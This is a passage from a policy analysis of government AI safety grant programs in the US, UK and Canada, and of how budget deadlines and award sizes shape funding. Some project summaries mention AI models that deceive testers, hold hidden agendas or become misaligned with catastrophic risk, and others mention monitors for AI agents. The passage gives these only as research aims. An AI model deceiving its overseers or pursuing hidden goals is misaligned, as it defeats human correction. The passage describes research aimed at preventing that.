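CPS-VO, a website for researchers on computer-controlled machinery, lists two awards from the second round, both running from October 2024 to September 2027. Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University is testing and repairing the software of autonomous vehicles in near-collisions. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech is combining machine learning that uses an explicit model of the surroundings with machine learning that does not. The abstract for his project, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, draws on control theory,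 the mathematics of steering physical systems, and mentions future autonomous systems "with embodied intelligence". The planned total for this round was $20 million, but the amount actually awarded is uncertain.

The program then ended on schedule. Its solicitation covered only fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and NSF has since archived it. In February 2025 the grantees met at the University of Pennsylvania with a wider group of researchers. Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) that most of the program's investigators came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) or cyber-physical systems (machines that software controls). The organizers therefore invited people who work on machine-learning theory and language models. One of the four discussion groups covered attacks on language models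 and AI agents, although the solicitation had excluded research on adversaries. NSF had already completed both rounds of awards by then, so the wider range of topics did not affect them.

### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. It began with over £15 million from a coalition that included Canadian public bodies, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later.

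The institute set a narrower subject than NSF had. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project had to address one of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from endangering "our collective security" even if they try to, or how to design systems that do not try to. Academics, nonprofits and companies could apply.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Each shortlisted team then worked with the institute's staff on its plan, its budget and its account of how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals in depth and selected 60.

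About seven in eight applicants failed the first screening, and 59% of those who passed won funding. The institute's staff appear to have had more influence than NSF program officers normally do, because they narrowed the field and then helped the remaining applicants write the proposals that reviewers read. An official who wanted to either back or avoid unusual research could have done so much more easily through this process than through an ordinary NSF panel.

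The institute also monitors its grantees more closely. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* provided for monthly payments in arrears, each dependent on a report of progress against milestones. Grantees can get cloud computing and regular advice from an alignment researcher at the institute.

The three projects the institute chose to describe differ widely. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing what it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. To reduce the risk of deception or hidden agendas, LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own aims.

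The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. Among other questions, they are studying what a designer can achieve by choosing what an AI system remembers and forgets, which nobody can do with human employees. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Existing optimizers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Their method should follow a known probability distribution, and they will test whether they can use it to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

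Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, whose role is to guide its research focus. The institute says the grants were selected through its own assessment, the expert reviewers and the moderation board.

Individual grants from UK AISI's Alignment Project range from £50,000 to £1 million. This range is a safer guide to their size than an average found by dividing £27 million by 60 projects, because £27 million is the total for the whole fund. When the first awards were announced in February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described that sum as "available" and announced a second round for the summer. By August, the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, described more than £27 million as already awarded to more than 60 projects, which is hard to reconcile with the February account.

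The second round did not go ahead as planned. According to the August version of the website, applications were closed and the institute was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Canada's Catalyst Grants

The Canadian program is much smaller. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs it with federal money as part of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists ten projects, each with $100,000 for one year and support for up to two postdoctoral researchers. Brooks does not explain how CIFAR chose them.

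CIFAR grouped the projects under misinformation, trustworthy language models and real-world safety. In the first group, Matthew Taylor and Brian McQuinn are building a tool that combines AI with human experts to detect foreign interference in politics. In the second, Gauthier Gidel is automating the search for weaknesses in language models with techniques that researchers first used to fool image classifiers. In the third, Alán Aspuru-Guzik's project is a safety system for automated chemistry laboratories that includes a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Bengio also has a grant, for a way to uncover the hidden reasons behind a language model's answers. He hopes to turn it into a monitor for AI agents.

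The program's co-directors, Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot, said they were particularly excited about the breadth of the projects, and presented the grants as a way to build a community of young researchers. Spreading $1 million across ten subjects serves both aims, regardless of how much it advances any one subject.

### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF developed AI Forge with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on AI testing and standards. AI Forge covers interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control (keeping AI systems reliably within limits), and adversarial robustness (resisting attempts to manipulate them). It is the only one of the four programs with an explicit national security purpose. DARPA expects the research to speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies.

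Officials first defined the research problems, holding a workshop with eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from the military, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government. DARPA then asked universities what they could contribute, and told them to expect "high-risk, high-reward" projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. It received nearly 130 responses.

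The first call for proposals was more modest, capping each project at $1.5 million, including overhead, with computing paid for separately, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the program's public website. Each university may submit only one five-page abstract, with a letter of endorsement from its administration. A governing council picks the best abstracts, invites those teams to a "Pitch Day" and then selects the winners. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the paperwork and negotiates the contracts. After 12 months, the teams must demonstrate their results to the council.

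The one-abstract rule moves part of the selection out of government. At a large university with several strong AI groups, someone on campus has to decide which of them may apply, and the ideas rejected at that stage never appear in federal records. University leaders want to win and may well prefer their best-known laboratory, so this filter could favor conventional projects even if DARPA's officials would not.

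In August 2026, the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA's own page still listed no awards in October. AI Forge is therefore evidence of how officials design a program, but not yet of what they fund.

### Classifying the NSF projects

People who worry about catastrophic risk often say that public money goes to self-driving cars and robots. Readers can check this claim against the 11 NSF projects in the first round. NSF published a one- or two-sentence summary of each, and universities have described some at greater length.

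The projects can be sorted by the system they study. A project belongs under "vehicles and robots" if a public description names a vehicle or robot as the thing to be made safe or as the test case. "Control systems" covers other systems that act on the physical world, such as power grids. "Generative AI" covers language models and other models that produce content such as text or images. Projects that develop a general method with no named system go under "none named".

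The harm category is based on the most serious harm that a project's description names. "Accident" means that a machine or physical process fails dangerously, and "unwanted behavior" means that an AI model produces biased, harmful or unintended results. "Catastrophic" requires a very large harm from advanced AI, a loss of human control, or an AI that deceives or works against the people in charge of it. If a project aims at safety in general, its harm is "unspecified".

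| University | Aim of the project | System | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detect data unlike anything in training | None named | Unspecified |
| Princeton | Monitor robots and self-driving cars and step in when needed | Vehicles and robots | Accident |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Keep power systems safe in rare events | Control systems | Accident |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Give safety guarantees for reinforcement learning | None named | Unspecified |
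| Pennsylvania | Build a reinforcement learning framework with guarantees | None named (doubtful) | Unspecified |
| Harvard | Keep generative AI such as ChatGPT to its intended behavior | Generative AI | Unwanted behavior (doubtful) |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Help autonomous systems adapt to unknown obstacles | Control systems (doubtful) | Accident |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Connect a system's design with what it meets in use | Vehicles and robots (doubtful) | Accident |
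| Virginia | Stress-test self-driving software with rare scenarios | Vehicles and robots | Accident |
| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Measure and verify the safety of autonomous systems | Vehicles and robots (doubtful) | Accident |
| UCLA, Illinois | Check and enforce safety limits on AI that generates sequences | Generative AI (doubtful) | Unwanted behavior |

By this rule, four projects study vehicles or robots, two study other control systems, two study generative AI, and three don't name a system. Six address accidents, two address unwanted behavior, three don't specify the harm, and none clearly addresses catastrophic risk.

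Several of these projects could belong in other categories. The joint Pennsylvania and Berkeley project is under robots because of Mallon's account of the four-legged robot, but NSF's summary does not mention a machine. The Nebraska project is there because Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* lists autonomous vehicles, robotics and industrial automation as its likely uses. The Illinois and South Carolina summary mentions "unknown obstacles", which suggests something that moves, but does not specify what. The Pennsylvania project on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, may belong with the robots because its team includes robotics experts, but the method can also train language models.

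The UCLA and Illinois project is probably about language models, though NSF's summary doesn't mention them. The Harvard project, *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, is the hardest to classify by the harm it addresses. Long-term safety could well include preventing a loss of human control, but the summary mentions only assurances that AI systems "will not stray from their intended behavior".

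Among the projects whose NSF summaries name a specific kind of system, three study physical machines and one studies generative AI. If every doubtful case and both reinforcement learning projects are classified by their most likely physical use, the count is eight to two. Physical machines are the majority either way, though the size of that majority is uncertain. Alur and colleagues' description of the investigators' backgrounds and the two known awards from the second round also suggest a focus on physical machines.

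The critics are therefore roughly right about the subjects of this program, but researchers often use robots simply because they are convenient for testing a general idea. Matni and Pappas want their robot to recognize when a situation lies outside its training, which would be useful in almost any AI system. A count of subjects cannot show whether their method would work on a language model that had learned to deceive its testers.

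Searching the abstracts for a word like "catastrophic" would not give a better answer. Participants at the 2025 workshop defined safety partly as avoiding catastrophic failures, but they agreed that the same action could be a minor inconvenience in one place and a catastrophe in another. One of their examples was a robot that spills water in the home of somebody who needs care. Because this community can use the word for a serious local accident, a keyword search would return projects that are not about catastrophic risk. It would also miss a project that described loss of control in other terms.

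### Comparing Canada and the UK

The same rule works for the ten Canadian projects if a category is added for harm that people cause on purpose by attacking an AI system or spreading false information. NSF had excluded most research on such harm from its program.

For the UK, this section has to rely on a sample of five of the 60 awards. The AI Security Institute described three of the projects when it announced the awards. The other two are at Stanford's department of management science and engineering. Ben Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned AI system "that poses catastrophic risk". John Duchi leads a project on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

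| | NSF, first round (11) | Canada (10) | UK sample (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System studied** | | | |
| Vehicles and robots | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Control systems | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Generative AI | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Other, or none named | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Harm addressed** | | | |
| Accident | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Deliberate misuse or attack | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Unwanted behavior | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 0 | 2 |
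| Unspecified | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The Canadian grants lean toward generative AI, though some are hard to classify. Gillian Hadfield's project trains AI agents to reason about human norms through debate, and Sheila McIlraith's turns rules for AI agents into a form that people can check. Both count as generative AI because most current agents run on language models, though this isn't explicit in either description. Foutse Khomh, Lei Ma and Randy Goebel are testing models that handle several kinds of data, with uses in robotics, coding and autonomous driving, so their project could equally be classified under robots.

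None of the ten mentions a catastrophic harm. Bengio's monitor for AI agents, Hadfield's research on alignment and McIlraith's on the risks of agents could all help to prevent one, and a more generous reader would count two or three of them as work on catastrophic harm. The tool for detecting foreign interference might not count as AI safety research, because it uses AI to solve a political problem.

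In the UK sample, Van Roy's project meets the rule for catastrophic harm outright, and LawZero's meets it because it aims to prevent deception and hidden agendas. The Yale and MIT economists write about controlling advanced AI, and the Stanford optimizer team writes about misaligned solutions. Counting those two projects as well would put four of the sample's five projects in the catastrophic harm row.

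These five projects are a poor basis for estimating what the other 55 are about. The institute picked three to show the range of its portfolio, and a university department publicized its own two. Even in a random sample of five, finding two projects on catastrophic risk would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The five do show that the UK fund has paid for some research explicitly about catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether any of the 11 NSF projects are explicitly about it.

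The result also depends on whether one classifies by the project descriptions or by the call for proposals. Every UK applicant had to address AI systems that might endanger collective security, so classifying by the call would put all 60 under catastrophic risk. NSF's solicitation left some room for the same concern. Its list of undesirable behavior included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what many alignment researchers fear from advanced AI, but only the Harvard summary comes near that concern.

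Applicants write to fit the call, so an expert on optimizers has reason to mention misalignment when applying to the UK institute and physical safety when applying to NSF. Some of the difference between the two portfolios may therefore come from how applicants described similar research. This seems unlikely to explain all of it, since work on self-driving cars differs in substance from mathematical modeling of misalignment.

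Comparing NSF in 2023 with the UK in 2025 also mixes differences between agencies with changes in AI itself. NSF's first deadline came six months after ChatGPT's release, when few academics had large projects on language models ready to propose. Applicants to the Canadian and UK programs had about two more years to learn about these models. AI Forge will provide a fairer comparison once it makes awards, because NSF is involved again, but language models now dominate the field.

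The tables also count projects rather than money. NSF capped one kind of award at $800,000 and the other at $1.5 million, and the largest UK grant was twenty times the smallest. Catastrophic-risk research could therefore have received a larger or smaller share of the money than its share of the projects.

The biggest gap is information about declined proposals. The 11 awards don't show whether NSF's officers turned down good research on deception in language models or never received any. The UK institute has more than 740 unsuccessful applications from its first round. It could classify them by subject and publish the totals without naming applicants, which would let outsiders see whether the projects it declined differed from those it funded.

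## Does the deadline for spending a budget change what is funded?

Program officers have to choose projects that meet a standard, and they have to do it by a deadline. Congress gives most US agencies money that they must obligate by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. After that, an agency cannot use the remainder for new commitments. The balance stays in an expired account for five years, in case old obligations need adjusting, and then returns to the Treasury.

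NSF has more time than most because its research account stays open for two years. But NSF has traditionally obligated the money in the first year anyway, Kei Koizumi of the Union of Concerned Scientists said in Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026). Most of the money is paid out later. NSF paid out only about $780 million of the $6.6 billion in its 2025–26 research account during the first year, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Appropriations, Outlays, and Balances*.

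An agency with a second year to spend its money may still hurry, because legislators can take a leftover balance as a sign that it needs less. In 2008, Senator Tom Coburn accused the Justice Department of holding on to "unneeded and unspent money" that belonged to taxpayers. A program officer who leaves a third of her budget unspent because few proposals were good might have her next budget cut by the same amount.

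### The September surge in purchasing

The best evidence on spending deadlines comes from government contracts. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that US agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week during the rest of the year. In a working paper with the same title (2013), they explained the surge with a model in which nobody is lazy or dishonest.

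An agency divides a budget B between two half-years. Spending x in a half-year produces a value of αv(x), where v rises more and more slowly because the agency does its best projects first. The number α measures how useful spending happens to be in that half-year, and the agency learns it only when the half-year begins. The agency chooses its first-half spending to maximize

α₁v(x₁) + E[α₂v(x₂)], where x₁ + x₂ ≤ B

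The agency keeps a reserve because an urgent need might arise in the second half of the budget period. If none does, it spends the reserve anyway, because leftover money is worth nothing to it. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when the value of the last dollar spent, αv′(x), is below its cost to the public, λ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget is $100 million, λ is 1, and the last dollar spent in each half-year is worth 50α/x, where x is that half's spending in millions. In a research program, α could stand for how many good proposals arrive. In each half, α is equally likely to be 0.5 (poor) or 1.5 (good). The agency spends $33 million in a poor first half or $60 million in a good one, leaving $67 million or $40 million for the second. Average spending is therefore about $47 million in the first half and $53 million in the second. If both halves are poor, the agency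 spends the whole $67 million in the second, and the last dollar is worth about 38 cents.

The contract data covered 14.6 million purchases worth $2.6 trillion between 2004 and 2009. The last week of the fiscal year accounted for 8.7% of spending, compared with 1.9% if agencies had spread it evenly, and every major agency had a surge. A former purchasing officer on the West Coast recalled getting a call every September 30 at 9 p.m., when the fiscal year had just ended in the East, asking whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left. Consistent with his account, spending on contracts under $100,000 rose by 75% in the Pacific time zone on the last day.

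A year-end surge need not be wasteful, because agencies can plan their late purchases in advance. Liebman and Mahoney measured quality using official ratings of 686 large information technology projects worth $130 billion. The ratings ran from 0 to 10 and combined cost, schedule and the judgment of the agency's chief information officer. Projects rated below 4 made up 48.7% of spending on projects that began in the last week of a fiscal year, compared with 8.6% for projects that began in the rest of the year. A few very large, poorly rated projects account for much of this gap. The shares are 10.6% and 5.7% when every project counts equally.

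Liebman and Mahoney also tested two other explanations. The gap was about as large among projects from the same purchasing office, which is evidence against the explanation that the least competent offices leave things late. Information officers who had arrived more recently gave similar ratings, which also counts against the explanation that officers marked projects down because they remembered the rush. One weakness is that the result depends entirely on the information officers' judgment. Year-end projects did not have significantly worse cost or schedule ratings, but those ratings are less informative because agencies can reset targets they have missed.

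The Justice Department offers a comparison because it can carry unused money into a fund for later technology projects. Only 3.4% of its technology spending came in the last week of the fiscal year, against 12.1% at other agencies. Its spending on other purchases surged about as much as it did elsewhere, so being able to carry money over probably reduces the rush. The evidence that it improves quality is much weaker, because only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week, though that project had the highest rating of the 15.

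Liebman and Mahoney then simulated letting agencies across the government carry over unspent money. They estimated that an agency could achieve the same value with 13% less money, provided Congress did not cut its next budget in response. A four-month grace period would bring 90% of the benefit. NSF already has what amounts to a twelve-month grace period, so the legal deadline is a weak explanation for its choices. If its officers still hurry, the likelier reasons are habit and fear of how Congress will interpret unspent money. In the model, an agency that expects Congress to subtract every leftover dollar from its next budget never carries anything over.

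### Grants are harder to rush

An official can't order a good research proposal in late September the way they could order office furniture. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) cites one university's report that its successful NSF proposals now wait an average of 395 days. An officer with money left in September therefore has to choose from proposals already reviewed. In an established field this may do little harm, because the best proposal below the cutoff is often nearly as good as the worst one above it.

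Direct evidence on grants is sparse. Physics Today reported that NSF's grant activity typically slows in September, the opposite of the pattern in purchasing. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, awards usually speed up toward the end of the year, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). Neither pattern shows whether late grants are worse. No study seems to have compared the results of September grants with those of other grants, as Liebman and Mahoney did for technology projects.

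Counting September transactions can also mislead. Carlile (2026), in *The Rescission Package at Year-End*, examined accounts that the president had asked Congress to cancel. In one, officials made 108 changes to 93 refugee shelter grants in the last week of fiscal year 2026, but they changed only which year's money paid for the grants. In another, the Minority Business Development Agency made 12 new grants worth $20.8 million on September 14, after making none the year before. The threat of cancellation may have influenced the timing of these new grants more than the ordinary deadline did.

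### A fixed budget and too few strong proposals

Deadlines probably matter more in a new field. Suppose an AI safety program has $10 million for the year, about what NSF planned for each round of its own, and each award is $1 million. Suppose also that only six proposals are both strong and clearly about AI safety. After funding those six, the officer has $4 million left and, broadly, three options.

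She can fund four weaker proposals on the subject. Their low scores will make this hard to defend, although even a mediocre project may train people whom a small field needs. She can widen the topic and fund four strong proposals in a related area, such as robot navigation. Or she can carry the money over or pass it to another program, and explain to her superiors why she needed less than she requested.

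Widening the topic looks safest to the officer because she spends the budget on time and every award has good reviews. By Liebman and Mahoney's standard, she should give the money up if the four extra projects would do less good than the same dollars would elsewhere. If the field is growing fast, carrying the money over could be better still, because next year's applicants may be much stronger. But a superior who looks only at the balance can't tell whether she is waiting for better applicants or failed to find enough work to fund.

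A program officer who expects few strong applicants may write a broad solicitation long before the fiscal year ends in September. Her program will then spend its money steadily all year. So the lack of a September spending surge at NSF is only weak evidence that the need to spend has no effect on what it funds.

An agency's internal records could show what an officer did, though each sign has another possible cause.

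| The officer's choice | Sign in the records | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fund weaker proposals | The lowest score that wins funding drops near the deadline or in years with few applicants | A harsher group of reviewers |
| Widen the topic | Scores hold up, but later awards or solicitations move away from the original subject | A sincere change of mind about what matters |
| Give the money up | The program ends the year with a balance, or its money moves to another program | Superiors who held the money back |

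To tell whether the deadline changes what is funded, outsiders would need the panels' ranked lists, including declined proposals, the date of each recommendation, the drafts of the solicitation, and the program's opening and closing budgets. NSF's public award data include the dates of awards but not the rankings. NSF spent slightly more than planned in the first round of its safety program, so its officers evidently found enough proposals they were willing to fund. The spending does not show how many of those proposals were strong or how closely they fit the subject.

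### NSF holds money back

Since 2025, many NSF officers have had money they could not spend. NSF made 10,937 awards in fiscal year 2024, 8,647 in 2025 and 6,218 in 2026, according to *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. NSF gives a slightly lower total for 2025 of 8,377 competitive awards, or about 19% of 43,532 proposals. Agarwal reported that the directorate that covers computing and AI had made 474 awards by early July 2026, compared with an average of 838 by that point in 2021–24.

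NSF obligated $6.4 billion in research funds in 2026, down from $8.3 billion, and ended the year with more than $1 billion unspent. The fall had little to do with Congress, which had cut NSF's budget by only 3%. Quinn (2026) noted in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF, unlike some other agencies, did not have to return the money that year.

Several controls slowed or stopped awards before the legal deadline. The White House budget office barred NSF from using research funds until ten business days after it submitted a detailed spending plan, according to OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*. Without a plan, NSF could pay only salaries and legally required bills. Grant Witness (2026), a nonprofit that tracks federal grants, found that NSF made no awards from June 4 through June 12. Eos, an earth science magazine, reported that cuts during the year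 reduced the biology directorate's budget by $200 million.

NSF also set its own deadline, requiring staff to submit all new awards by August 3, eight weeks before the fiscal year ended, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by *Nature* (Wen, 2026, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, "New NSF Grants at a 40-Year Low"). About $1 billion had gone into a central account that the core programs could not use. An anonymous employee said most of it was for "Grand Research Challenges", an initiative in fields such as AI and advanced materials. NSF's spokesperson gave a similar reason for the carry-over, saying the agency wanted to invest in priorities in line with the administration's.

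Physics Today reported that NSF told program officers in the physical sciences to hold off on new awards, even for proposals that had passed review. The unspent billion dollars is therefore not evidence that officers lacked good proposals, but a future budget committee could still take it as a sign that NSF needs less money.

NIH followed the more familiar pattern of speeding up before the deadline. From May through July 2025, its spending was about 20% behind the previous year's, but it obligated everything by September 30, according to AAMC. To do so, it made an unusual number of large lump-sum awards. NIH spent its full budget again in 2026. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, told a congressional subcommittee that his "job is to make sure every single dollar goes out", according to the Association of American Universities.

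### Paying for a whole grant at the start

An agency can pay for a three-year grant in yearly installments or obligate all the money when the grant begins. Obligating it all up front uses a budget quickly and leaves none of the grant to be funded from later budgets, but the agency makes fewer new awards while it switches from installments.

Suppose a program has $12 million a year and makes ten new grants annually, each worth $1.2 million over three years. If it pays in annual installments of $400,000, it has 30 grants running at a time, which use the whole budget. If it starts paying for new grants up front, it still owes $8 million that year on the 20 older grants, and the remaining $4 million pays for only three new ones, with a little left over. It can afford about seven new grants the next year and ten from the third year on. If it also pays off the old grants at once, it can make no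 new grants in the first year but can make ten again in the second. Either way, the program makes about ten fewer grants in total because of the switch, while spending its full budget throughout.

NSF has long paid for most of its grants up front, so its changeover was less drastic. According to Briefly's summary of an analysis in *Science*, NSF cut the number of new installment grants from 2,600 to 1,100 in 2025 and paid off some existing ones early. Total spending stayed at about $8.2 billion, but new research grants fell from 11,000 to about 8,800. An unnamed NSF employee said the agency wanted fewer future commitments in case Congress passed the president's proposed cut. By 2026, according to Wen, NSF had barred staff from making installment awards in most cases.

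NSF's graduate fellowships are the clearest example. Grant Witness calculated that NSF obligated about $112,000 per new fellow in 2024 and $258,000 in 2025, when it began paying for all three years at once. The number of new fellows fell from 2,036 to 1,500, even though NSF obligated more money in total. Grant Witness expected only about 1,100 new fellows in 2026 if the practice continued, but NSF chose a record 2,599. At the 2025 rate they would have cost $670 million, more than twice what Congress provided for the program, so NSF probably went back to paying for most of them year by year.

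NSF defends longer and larger awards as a way to reduce researchers' paperwork, and a safety researcher may find it easier to hire staff with three years of money already committed. But each award is riskier for the program officer, who can no longer stop a failing project simply by withholding the next installment. She also has fewer awards to make during the transition to these awards. If she responds by picking the proposals that reviewers agree on, unconventional research will be the first to lose funding, but no published NSF data show whether this has happened.

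The money that NSF carried over from 2026 has a firm deadline of September 30, 2027. In August, the budget office estimated the balance at $1.7 billion, according to OpenOMB. If NSF is slow to set up the Grand Research Challenges, officers may have to find good AI proposals for a large budget in a few months. The scores of the last proposals they fund would then be a direct test of whether the deadline lowers quality.

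## Why do agencies make many modest awards?

NSF mostly makes modest awards, even though an officer with a large budget and little time could spend it fastest on a few very large ones. Its competitive awards in fiscal year 2025 averaged $260,362, according to Monmouth University, citing NSF's financial report. That is probably the amount per year, since the year's 8,377 awards would otherwise total only $2.2 billion, far less than NSF commits annually. From 2014 to 2016, 80% of NSF's research grantees had a single grant and 2% had four or more, according to NSF's merit review report for 2016.

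### Success rates

NSF's funding rate is the percentage of reviewed proposals that receive awards. Applicants follow it because it helps them judge whether a proposal is worth the weeks it takes to write. Legislators see it in NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*, which presents it as a way to gauge the effect of different budgets. In its overview of NSF's *Merit Review Process Fiscal Year 2021 Digest* (2023), the National Science Board noted that the rate fell from 28% to 26% in 2021 but added, more encouragingly, that 43% of the people who applied over three years had won at least one award. Universities also lobby over funding rates. After the success rate at NIH dropped to 17%, the lowest in 30 years, the Association of American Universities warned that fewer awards mean fewer "shots on goal".

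With a fixed budget, an agency can raise the rate only by making awards smaller or attracting fewer proposals:

funding rate = budget / (average award × number of proposals)

NSF funded 19% of proposals in 2025. To get back to 26% with the same money and the same proposals, it would have to cut the average award by about a quarter. If it doubled the average award instead, it would fund fewer than 10% of proposals.

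Between 2006 and 2016, NSF supported more researchers but paid for less of each person's time. The number of senior researchers on its grants rose by 52%, while the salary budgeted for the researcher on a single-investigator grant fell from 1.45 months to 0.72. One would expect this from an agency protecting its success rate, though universities may also have changed what they asked for.

### Geography and fairness

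NSF also has a legal duty to spread its money. Its founding act of 1950 directed it to "avoid undue concentration" of research. Congress later found, in the U.S. Code's *Experimental Program to Stimulate Competitive Research*, that 28 states and other jurisdictions together received only about 12% of NSF's research funding. That program, EPSCoR (the E now stands for "Established"), began in 1979 to help such places compete. A state or territory qualifies if it received 0.75% or less of NSF's funding over the latest five years, according to NSF's *Annual Evaluation and Evidence Plan FY 2025* (2024). The current list, which includes Alabama and Wyoming, will stay fixed through fiscal year 2027, according to NSF's *EPSCoR Criteria for Eligibility*.

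A 2022 law added numerical targets. Under the U.S. Code, institutions in these places should get at least 17% of most NSF research and education money in fiscal year 2026, rising to 20% in 2029. The targets apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and must be consistent with merit review, but if NSF misses one, its director must explain why to Congress and submit a plan for complying. Roll Call's *Underfunded states to get boost in high tech research money* (2022) reported that senators from both parties backed an expansion, and quoted the Mississippi Republican Roger Wicker calling geographic diversity "vital to American innovation".

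Two details of EPSCoR give officers an incentive to consider which state an applicant is in. When several universities share an award, NSF may count all of it toward the target if the lead university is in an eligible state, even if most of the work happens elsewhere. EPSCoR also helps pay for good proposals that other NSF programs have reviewed. If an officer has enough money for ten awards of $1 million each, and EPSCoR pays half the cost of two of them, she can fund an eleventh.

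Universities in Nebraska and South Carolina, both EPSCoR states, took part in two of the 11 projects in the first round of NSF's AI safety program. That is 18% of the projects. The legal target for that year was 15.5% of the money, but it applies to NSF as a whole, and two projects are too few to distinguish a geographic preference from chance.

Agencies also aim for fairness among types of institution. The National Science Board (2025) recommended that NSF seek proposals and reviewers from a wider range of institutions, regions and employers. The 2022 law created a pilot program in which at least 35% of each award must go to universities with smaller research operations. These goals are openly stated and lawful, so an officer who pursues them is carrying out part of NSF's mission. Pursuing them could still weaken a safety program if only a few universities have people who can do the research.

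### Protection against one bad award

Making many awards limits how bad any single one can look. Suppose an officer has $10 million and each project has a 50% chance of producing nothing. If she spends it all on one award, she has a 50% chance of having nothing to show. If she makes twenty awards of $500,000, about ten will probably produce nothing, but the chance that all twenty do is about one in a million, as long as they fail independently.

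Making many small awards protects a program officer only if critics care more about the size of the largest failure than about the number of failures. Small awards can also embarrass an agency. Senator Proxmire's first Golden Fleece Award went to an $84,000 study, and twenty project titles give a critic more to choose from than one. No study seems to have measured how much fear of a conspicuous failure affects award size.

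### How officers weigh these reasons

NSF lets officers consider "portfolio balance and amount of funding available" as well as the reviews. According to slides from UC Irvine, officers balance the portfolio after panels sort proposals into three to five bins. Balance can include geography, since *Merit Review Facts*, an older NSF guide, mentions diversity in the regions and types of institution that NSF supports. No published evidence seems to show how much weight officers give to each factor.

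Some officers may want to spread awards even without outside pressure. Only slightly more than half of the NSF staff surveyed by the National Science Board agreed that NSF's reviewers came from a sufficiently representative range of backgrounds and institutions. But an officer who wants a wider range of reviewers may not want a wider range of grantees.

NSF's own records could give a better answer. Proposals in the same bin have roughly equal support from reviewers, so if officers fund the ones from Nebraska more often than the ones from Massachusetts, geography is probably affecting the decision. Comparing proposals in the same bin by budget would show whether officers also favor cheaper ones.

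However, an officer can balance only her own program. Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that Danish funding went disproportionately to a small elite of researchers and a narrow set of topics. They thought this was partly because funders had overlapping priorities and did not coordinate. Something similar could happen in AI safety, where Yoshua Bengio has a Canadian grant and the nonprofit he founded has a British one. Each program's awards may look well spread even if the field depends on a few well-known people.

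### Do small grants produce more science?

The political reasons for spreading money would matter less if spreading also produced the best research. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, tested whether it does, using data on 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. All had won grants in 2002 from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, Canada's main funder of university science. Fortin and Currie compared each researcher's funding over four years with how many papers they published, how often those papers and their best paper were cited, and how many of their papers were very highly cited.

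They modeled a researcher's impact I as a function of funding F:

I = aF^b

If b is less than 1, doubling a grant less than doubles its impact. Splitting the money between two similar researchers multiplies the total impact by 2^(1−b). For papers in animal biology, b was 0.40, so two half-sized grants would produce about 52% more papers than one full-sized grant. For citations in chemistry, b was 1.14, so one full-sized grant would produce about 10% more citations than two half-sized grants, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from 1. The evidence against large grants is therefore weaker in chemistry than in the other two fields.

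Funding explained at most 28% of the variation in researchers' impact, and only 3% on some measures. Researchers with the same funding differed so much in impact that adding a second researcher mattered more than giving one researcher extra money. The best paper from one well-funded researcher received, on average, 14% fewer citations than the best paper from a random pair who each had half as much funding. Researchers whose funding later increased did not become more productive on average.

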